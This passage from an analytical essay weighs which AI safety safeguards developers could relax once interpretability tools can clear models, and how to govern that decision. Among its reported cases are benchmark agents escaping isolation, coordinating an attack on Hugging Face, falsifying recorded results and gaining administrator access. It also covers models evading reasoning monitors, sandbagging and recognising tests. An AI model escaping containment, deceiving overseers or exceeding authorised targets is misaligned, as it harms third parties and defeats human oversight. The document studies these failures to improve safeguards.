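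When a model is cleared, developers could therefore relax these measures without abandoning them. They might give agents access to more systems and review a sample of their work instead of all of it. Reviewing less could save a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer, yet the company monitors all outside use in which Astra can operate tools, which takes significant computing power.

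### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a good case for asking whether knowing an agent's aims could replace containment. OpenAI was running an internal research model with reduced safeguards to measure its hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

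The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

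Even with that material, it was hard to establish what the agents wanted. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. METR had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to check these labels in detail, and OpenAI's account, published the same day, still describes the search for solutions as a primary driver. Investigators who read the same agents' internals might find a similar mixture of motives.

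The agents also had nothing to gain from the attack. Many had already worked out their flags by a shortcut, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so they could have submitted them and passed. An auditor who correctly identified the goal as "pass the test" would also have needed to find this false belief to predict the attack.

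An audit before the evaluation would also have missed the goals that some agents picked up during it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. No scan could have found that goal beforehand, although a good one might have found a readiness to take orders from strangers. Behaviour also depended on the setting. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Even copies of the same model made different choices. A few refused to take part, while METR found that over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in.

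So reading the agents' aims would not have replaced containment. OpenAI wanted to learn how well the model could hack, which would require a secure enclosure even if the model's aims were good. But an audit could have helped much earlier. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and OpenAI found in retrospect that this kind of cheating had increased during one of the training runs behind the model. Tools at the detection rung might have revealed the trend while the company could still change the training. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, but The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate this after serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers.

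Containment didn't work either, because the agents escaped through unknown flaws. Much of what an internals reading might have revealed was already available in plain text, but OpenAI's systems for monitoring written reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though this may be too favorable because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Staff had also noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or did not act on. Better tools would not have helped if nobody had run them or acted on the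 results.

The attack also shows how safeguards can fail together. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. Days after the attack, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An interpretability monitor running on that cluster might have failed along with the containment. To keep the monitor independent of containment, developers have to run it on systems the agents can't reach.

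### Readable reasoning

A second AI can read an agent's chain of thought to learn what it is planning at that moment and flag anything suspicious. The system can then block the action or send it to a reviewer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can work because developers often reward a model for its final answer without directly judging the reasoning text, so the text may reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. According to Gizmodo, the paper also called this form of oversight "fragile".

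Monitorability has since declined. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that the decline held across most output lengths. Forkast reports that scores for a model's control over its own reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

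Astra's design, known as a looped transformer or recurrent depth, may be part of the explanation. The model passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, so it can do more of its reasoning without words. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

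These results are less alarming because most come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. The company also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Still, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought. Interpretability may have to replace chain-of-thought monitoring, which is failing anyway.

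A plan should treat reading a model's written reasoning separately from keeping that reasoning readable. Reading it takes only computing power, and developers should continue at every rung for as long as it is informative. Keeping it readable may mean giving up more efficient designs, and this is the restriction that interpretability could relax. Readable reasoning never justified clearing a model, so its replacement only has to catch at least as much as it did. Tools that detect problems would be enough, provided they could examine a model's internals while it was working.

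However, a looped design might defeat both text monitoring and interpretability tools, by moving reasoning out of the text and by making the internal computation longer and harder to follow. Miss rates from older designs would be poor evidence of how well the tools work on a looped model. A developer who wants to give up readable text should first test the tools on a model with the new design and compare them with text monitoring on the same planted flaws. The decision would also be hard to reverse once competitors had built products on opaque models.

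### The argument that a model is too weak

A developer who can't rule out that a model has bad aims may still be able to argue that it lacks the ability to act on them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, used this argument for Claude Opus 4. They were moderately confident both that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection and that it had no consistent dangerous goals. They did not consider these two points sufficient, even together, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one.

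By February 2026, Anthropic was describing its models as strong and improving at long autonomous technical work. It based its assurance about sabotage on alignment assessments and monitoring, and did not mention weakness. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The argument that models are safe because they are weak therefore barely holds any longer for the most capable ones, whatever happens to interpretability.

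The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous will remain useful for smaller models. Interpretability tools could strengthen it by helping to check for sandbagging, which requires only the added evidence rung. At the clearance rung, developers could stop using weakness as an argument about misalignment. They would still have to test what a model can do, because a malicious user could exploit any dangerous ability it has.

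### Designs that do not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. One model would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. The system would not pursue goals in the world, so it should have no reason to deceive people or seek power. Its designers also want to use it as a guardrail that judges the actions of ordinary AI agents.

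Dung and Mai find fewer weaknesses in this proposal than in most of the others they examine. It is the only one of the seven that does not depend on alignment training generalising well. They also raise serious objections. Such a system would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive to build something else. Agency might emerge in a sufficiently capable system. Even a system that only answers questions could manipulate its users or help someone with bad intentions.

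This hedge exists because of doubt that anyone can make an agent safe. Clearance would remove that doubt, and developers would then have little reason in general to prefer systems that can't act. But a plan should keep the design in reserve. Dung and Mai recommend maintaining alternatives that developers can switch to if conditions change, and think publicly funded projects may be better placed than companies to pay for them. Because it is trained so differently, a guardrail of this kind would also probably fail for different reasons than the interpretability tools, so it would be an attractive second safeguard.

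Well before interpretability could clear a system as safe, it could help detect agency that might emerge in a system designed without it. Auditors could look for signs of planning inside the system, and a confirmed finding would warn developers that the system was no longer non-agentic.

### Behavioural tests

Even if interpretability could show that a model had no bad aims, developers could drop only the contrived scenarios that tempt a model to reveal such aims. If it could not show this, they should keep every test, because interpretability can make behavioural tests more informative. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's tests, largely because it recognised them. Researchers could use the tests again once they had suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested.

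After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. In recent results without the public product's safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. As with Mythos 5.2's sandbox results, testers would have to repeat the test with the same signal suppressed to learn how much of the improvement is real.

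Behavioural tests also check the interpretability tools. If developers stopped running the tests, they would lose one of the few ways to discover that a tool had begun to miss things, and would have to wait for an incident to reveal it.

### Slowing down

A pause gives safety work time to catch up, but it is the most expensive hedge. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security and alignment, and kept its largest planned run of that stage on hold. In August, it reported significant costs and delays to its research.

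Clearance would remove the most common reason for a pause, which is that nobody knows whether the next model will be safe. Developers could then replace general slowdowns with specific ones, stopping a training run when an audit finds a problem and resuming once they have dealt with it. Before clearance, progress in interpretability could strengthen the case for a pause, because a six-month pause is more useful if the tools are likely to be ready by the end of it than if they are 20 years away.

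Some reasons for slowing down have nothing to do with misalignment. Anthropic warns that automated research could advance AI faster than governance can keep up, and that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". Society would need time to adapt even to models that did exactly what their users asked. So while a developer could relax its own slowdown when a model is cleared, governments should keep the ability to impose one.

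### Safeguards that never depended on misalignment

Several other safeguards protect against harmful human actions, or against the effects of AI that works as intended. No level of interpretability would make them unnecessary, and some would matter more.

The first of these is the security of a model's weights. A thief who copies an aligned model can retrain it, and precise editing tools would make that easier. This protection also reduces productivity, and Anthropic has built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security to find out by how much. In May 2026, it doubted that fully isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

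Defences against misuse have to withstand attackers who also have good AI. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with human participants in its bug bounties, which pay people to find weaknesses. Both tried to get answers to eight questions past three generations of filters that block help with biological weapons. The automated system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Such a system helps defenders find weaknesses before a release, but attackers could presumably build something similar. Interpretability helps somewhat, since developers can train a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to represent a dangerous request. They would still need filters, limits on access and investigations of suspicious users.

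Limits on concentrated power would become more important if interpretability succeeded, because anyone who could choose an AI's goals precisely could make a large workforce of AIs loyal to them personally. Anthropic wants to have complete records of its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees and models. These searches should help catch an employee who tampers with training. They would do much less to restrain the company's leaders, who control the records, so outsiders would need access too.

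Preparation for social disruption may become more urgent as well. Anthropic thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, in fields that affect the global balance of power. If clearance made people trust AI systems more, employers and armies would probably adopt them faster. This would bring the disruption forward without preparing people for it.

### How much redundancy to keep

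The strongest case for dropping hedges is that keeping them can harm people. If trustworthy AI could speed up medical research, each month of unnecessary restriction would lead to preventable deaths, which people rarely count against the safeguard that caused them. Burdensome safeguards can also make AI less safe. Dung and Mai call what developers give up to make a system safe a "safety tax", and argue that a higher tax gives developers a stronger incentive to avoid it. If careful companies fall behind because they keep every hedge, the most powerful models may come from companies without any.

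Redundant safeguards also produce more false alarms. If two of them each wrongly flag 5% of good models, and their errors are independent, together they flag nearly 10% (1 − 0.95²). When misalignment is rare, almost all alarms are false, and the staff who investigate them may stop taking them seriously.

The main argument for keeping the hedges is Nanda's portfolio view. He thinks no single method will give high reliability, and that developers should combine imperfect methods whose errors differ. He assumed that interpretability would not reach clearance, and his argument may not hold if it does. Developers would still have reason to keep the hedges, because they will never observe clearance directly. They will infer it from a miss rate measured on test models, and that rate could be badly wrong for natural flaws.

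Under the cost formula and the earlier figures, independent monitoring was worth $47.5 million because the tools missed only 5% of misaligned models. If they miss 40%, the same monitoring is worth $380 million. A developer who is 90% confident in the 5% figure, and thinks 40% is the alternative, should value the monitoring at about $81 million, which is 70% more than if the 5% figure were certain. Modest doubt about the tools therefore justifies keeping backup safeguards that would otherwise look too expensive.

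In Filan's *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, Albanie, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's safety plan, explains that the company likewise keeps a fairly diverse set of approaches because nobody knows how soon powerful AI will arrive. It also wants measures that it could put into practice at short notice. How quickly a safeguard could be restored also helps to decide which hedges to relax first. A company can restore full monitoring in days if it has kept the staff and software, but it might need years to rebuild expertise in non-agentic designs or return to models with readable reasoning.

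The portfolio view is more persuasive for safeguards that are easy to maintain than for burdensome ones. Reading the chain of thought is much less burdensome than a long pause, and it could catch some of the same problems. The best compromise is to relax the burdensome safeguards at clearance and use some of the freed resources to keep several easier ones that fail for different reasons. At detection, a developer could reasonably relax only the restriction on opaque designs.

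| Hedge | Rung needed | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing agents in tests of dangerous abilities | None is enough | Keep | The test itself is dangerous, even if the model's aims are good |
| Restricting and monitoring agents in ordinary use | Clearance | Relax | Mistakes, malicious instructions and goals picked up during a task remain possible |
| Reading the chain of thought | None is enough | Keep while it is informative | It is cheap and may catch what the tools miss |
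| Avoiding designs that make reasoning unreadable | Detection, measured on the new design | Relax | The tools only have to catch at least as much as text monitoring did |
| Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm | Clearance | Drop as an argument about misalignment | It is already failing for the most capable models |
| Preferring non-agentic designs | Clearance | Drop as a general rule, keep in reserve | They are less capable, but probably fail in different ways |
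| Contrived tests for bad aims | Clearance | Drop | Models often recognise them, and the tools would answer the same question |
| Other behavioural tests | None is enough | Keep | They cover competence and misuse, and help to check the tools |
| Slowing or pausing development | Clearance | Relax | Specific pauses could replace general ones, but society may still need time |
| Security, misuse defences, limits on power and social preparation | None is enough | Keep or strengthen | They never depended on whether models were misaligned |

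## Deciding when to relax a safeguard, and who decides

Suppose a safety plan lets a developer review fewer of its agents' transcripts once interpretability tools can clear a model. Someone has to decide whether the tools can do that, and it will usually be an executive who saves time and money by saying yes. The plan therefore needs a procedure for this decision that the developer fixes in advance and outsiders can check.

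### Writing the trigger before the evidence arrives

A trigger is a written statement of the result that would allow a developer to relax a particular safeguard. It should name the safeguard, the model, the test, the passing score and the person who signs off. For example, a developer might write that it will review one transcript in ten instead of all of them if auditors catch all 60 flaws planted in models they have never seen and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of clean models.

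Two of Anthropic's goals show why a trigger needs a clear standard. In February 2026, the company decided that its automated attack system would succeed if it found jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its restrictions) at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. The system met this standard in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal for alignment audits required only a meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods, so there was no comparable way to judge success, and Anthropic retired the goal.

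The developer also has to count failed attempts. Tools with a true miss rate of 5% have a 4.6% chance of catching all 60 flawed models in a test. If the developer repeats the test every quarter with 60 new models, and the tools never improve, it has a 31% chance (1 − 0.954⁸) of at least one perfect score within two years. It should therefore publish every attempt and demand a stronger result after a failure. In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei gives a related warning against consulting interpretability too often while adjusting a model's training. He wants developers to treat it like a hidden exam, because each look leaks a little information about it into the training.

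### Running the old and new safeguards together

Before dropping the old safeguard, the developer should run it alongside the new one for a fixed period, with separate reviewers who can't see each other's results. Suppose that in six months text monitoring finds 40 confirmed problems and the interpretability tools find 50, with 32 problems found by both. The tools caught 80% of what text monitoring found, so the developer would have missed eight problems without text monitoring.

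The overlap also gives an estimate of how many problems both methods missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the two lists are independent, the total is about 40 × 50 / 32, or 62.5. The lists contain 58 different problems, so both methods probably missed four or five. The true number is likely to be higher, because both methods tend to find the same easy cases, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

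Serious problems may be so rare that both lists stay empty. That would be very weak evidence that the tools can replace the monitoring, so the developer should also plant some problems during the trial.

### What to relax first, and what brings it back

Developers should begin with the safeguards that they can restore most easily. The times below are rough guesses.

| Step | What the developer keeps in order to reverse it | Time to restore |
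|---|---|---|
| Review a sample of agents' work instead of all of it | Monitoring software, trained staff and complete logs | Days |
| Give agents access to more systems | A record of every permission | Days, though any damage remains |
| Stop running contrived tests for bad aims | The scenarios, updated for new models | Weeks |
| Replace a general slowdown with specific pauses | A law or agreement that can slow every developer at once | Months or more |
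| Adopt a design whose reasoning nobody can read | A competitive model with readable reasoning | Years |

The last step doesn't fit this order neatly. It is the least reversible, but a developer could meet its standard first, because tools at the detection rung might justify it while the other four steps need clearance. In that case, the developer should try the opaque design on one tightly contained internal model and keep its commercial models readable until the tools have worked on the new design for at least a generation.

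The developer should also write down which events will bring a safeguard back:

- An incident or a behavioural test reveals a problem in a model that the tools had passed.
- The tools miss more planted flaws than the trigger allowed.
- The developer changes the model's architecture, or trains a model against the tools' readings.
- A new model is far more capable than any on which the developer has tested the tools.

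For the second of these, the developer could test the tools on 20 new planted flaws a month and restore the safeguard if the tools miss four or more. Tools with a 5% miss rate would fail this test in 1.6% of months. If the miss rate had risen to 20%, they would fail in 59% of months, so the developer would have an 83% chance of noticing the change within two months.

Restoring a safeguard is expensive, and executives will be tempted to put it off. Each relaxation should therefore expire when the next model arrives, so that they have to present new evidence to renew it.

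### What cannot wait

If a safeguard takes four years to build, and planners wait until 2028 to conclude that interpretability is late, they won't have it until 2032. They need to start on the slowest ones now, even if they expect the tools to succeed:

- **Verification hardware.** Harack and colleagues expect new features inside chips to take several years to reach enough data centres.
- **Security against states.** RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and its authors consider the highest impossible at present.
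- **Outside auditors.** Anthropic acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing its risk reports.
- **Records of training.** Nobody can recreate the saved versions of a model after its developer has deleted them.
- **The practical ability to pause.** A company needs contracts and finances that would survive withdrawing a model.

Developers can wait to write new test scenarios or hire more transcript reviewers, because they could do either within weeks.

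### Who checks the claim

At present, developers mostly judge for themselves whether their models are safe enough. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint board members, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. An internal advisory group may take part, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

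Anthropic brings in outside reviewers late. They receive a risk report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The company requires a review only when a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits important information. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also lets the trust request a review and requires the trust's approval of the reviewers, but the reviewers still can't block a decision.

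A developer should have to pass an outside test before relaxing a safeguard. An independent body could build the test models, keep them secret, run the trial and publish the score. A pass would allow the developer to relax the safeguard but not require it.

Such a body would need access to the model's weights, because an evaluator who can only question a model can't check a claim about its internals. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and practices in October, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given such evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

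Outsiders must also be able to repeat the measurements. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, OpenAI proposed at the end of November that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability level. It wanted to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

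### Would developers keep to it?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of model capability and committed the company to pause if they weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

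The company now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to delay its own most capable models to meet this standard only if it has a significant lead or if all its close competitors can already meet it. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old pledge was distorting the company's judgement. He says staff felt enormous pressure to find that a model was below the line, because they knew that declaring it over the line could force a very damaging pause. He doesn't think this led them to make unreasonable decisions. He also expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous, and he thinks a lone pause during that time would look like a false alarm. He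 prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and credits the old policy with pushing the company to build much stronger defences against jailbreaks.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. The policy requires nothing before a release, and he fears that the company will lose the practical ability to pause. He also points out that the commitments don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor has weaker safety measures. Some of the anger was about trust, and one critic in the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

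Williams and Freund take a more favourable view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They disliked the change at first but decided that honesty about constraints was better than a pledge the company would probably not have kept. The pledge had always included an exception for cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

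Companies can also change thresholds as they approach them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, and the company revised its definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, progress that is dramatically faster than it would be without AI doesn't meet the threshold if the overall rate is constant or slowing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Whether such a finding meets the threshold depends on what METR compared, so a trigger should specify beforehand which comparison counts.

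Karnofsky's account is a warning for the procedure proposed here, although the pressure would be in the opposite direction, with staff wanting the tools to pass because a pass saves money. That is a good reason to have the measurement done by people who gain nothing from a pass. It also suggests that the penalty for failure should be bearable for the company, such as a return to full transcript review, because people will look harder for ways to avoid a ruinous penalty.

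*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation earlier, before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This timing makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which took place before any release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

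Safety cases would work well for relaxing safeguards in stages. A developer that wanted to drop a safeguard would remove it from the safety case's argument, add the new interpretability evidence, and show a reviewer that the conclusion still followed. The reviewer could see how much the argument now depended on interpretability tools.

Companies have shown some restraint. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. But thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that was popular with customers.

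Anthropic's waiting period is a better measure of how much delay a developer will accept when acting alone. In November, Amodei recommended that all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve its successors, but Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of what he recommended. Developers may well follow a procedure that delays them by a few weeks, but for steps that could delay them by a year, a plan should rely on laws that also bind their competitors.

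### When success makes deployment riskier

One reader of Nanda's 2025 post worried that if interpretability tools worked extremely well but the rest of alignment remained unsolved, the result could still be a very dangerous system.

Relaxing a safeguard could leave people worse off even if the interpretability tools are accurate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and its developer confines it so tightly that it could do at most $1 billion of damage. If a misaligned model does all the damage it can, the expected loss is $100 million. A clean scan then lowers the chance of misalignment to 0.58%, and the developer gives the model enough access to do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss rises to $580 million. The scan cut the chance of misalignment about 17-fold, so increasing the possible damage by more than that raises the expected loss. A trigger for relaxing a safeguard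 should therefore limit how much access the model gains, as well as set the score the tools must reach.

A clean scan would also not rule out other dangers. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

Optimists can answer that the same tools would make restraint easier. Amodei compared slowing AI development for safety to stopping a freight train with a toe, but he thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make it "just barely possible". He saw interpretability as the most likely source of such evidence. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause training after its agents visibly misbehaved partly supports him. Convincing evidence of danger found inside a model might prompt a similar pause before anyone is harmed.

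Another participant in the discussion of Nanda's post doubted that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people. Developers can reduce this problem by confirming each discovery in the model's behaviour. They can start well before the tools are mature, because a confirmed discovery requires only the lowest level of reliability. Relying on clean results requires tools reliable enough for clearance, and doing so earlier creates false confidence. If developers published their discoveries and refused to treat clean results as permission to relax safeguards until the tools reached that level, interpretability would make them more cautious before it led them to take more risks.

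### Spending a lead

Amodei proposed a national version of the same restraint, in which democracies would use part of a one- or two-year lead over China to work on interpretability. He argued that if both sides reached powerful AI at the same time, neither would slow down.

The first difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't belong to any one company. An American developer that pauses may be overtaken by another American developer long before China catches up, so a government would have to make all of them wait. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead applies the same idea to a single company, but Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it has one.

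People also disagree about how far ahead the United States is in AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants the industry to slow down but still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

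Even a two-year lead might not be enough, because Amodei's 2025 estimates put a reliable scan at least three years after powerful AI could arrive. He could argue that partial progress is still valuable, and he would be right if the extra time raised the tools' detection rate from 60% to 95%. The time is worth much less if companies use it for other things. During its delay this autumn, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. This work was useful, but it didn't make models easier to interpret.

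A government could therefore use its lead a few months at a time. It might require a three-month wait, have independent auditors measure the tools on new test models, and extend the wait only if the miss rate was falling and the country was still clearly ahead. If the tools had stopped improving, it could save the remaining time for security or containment, where a few more months might do more good.
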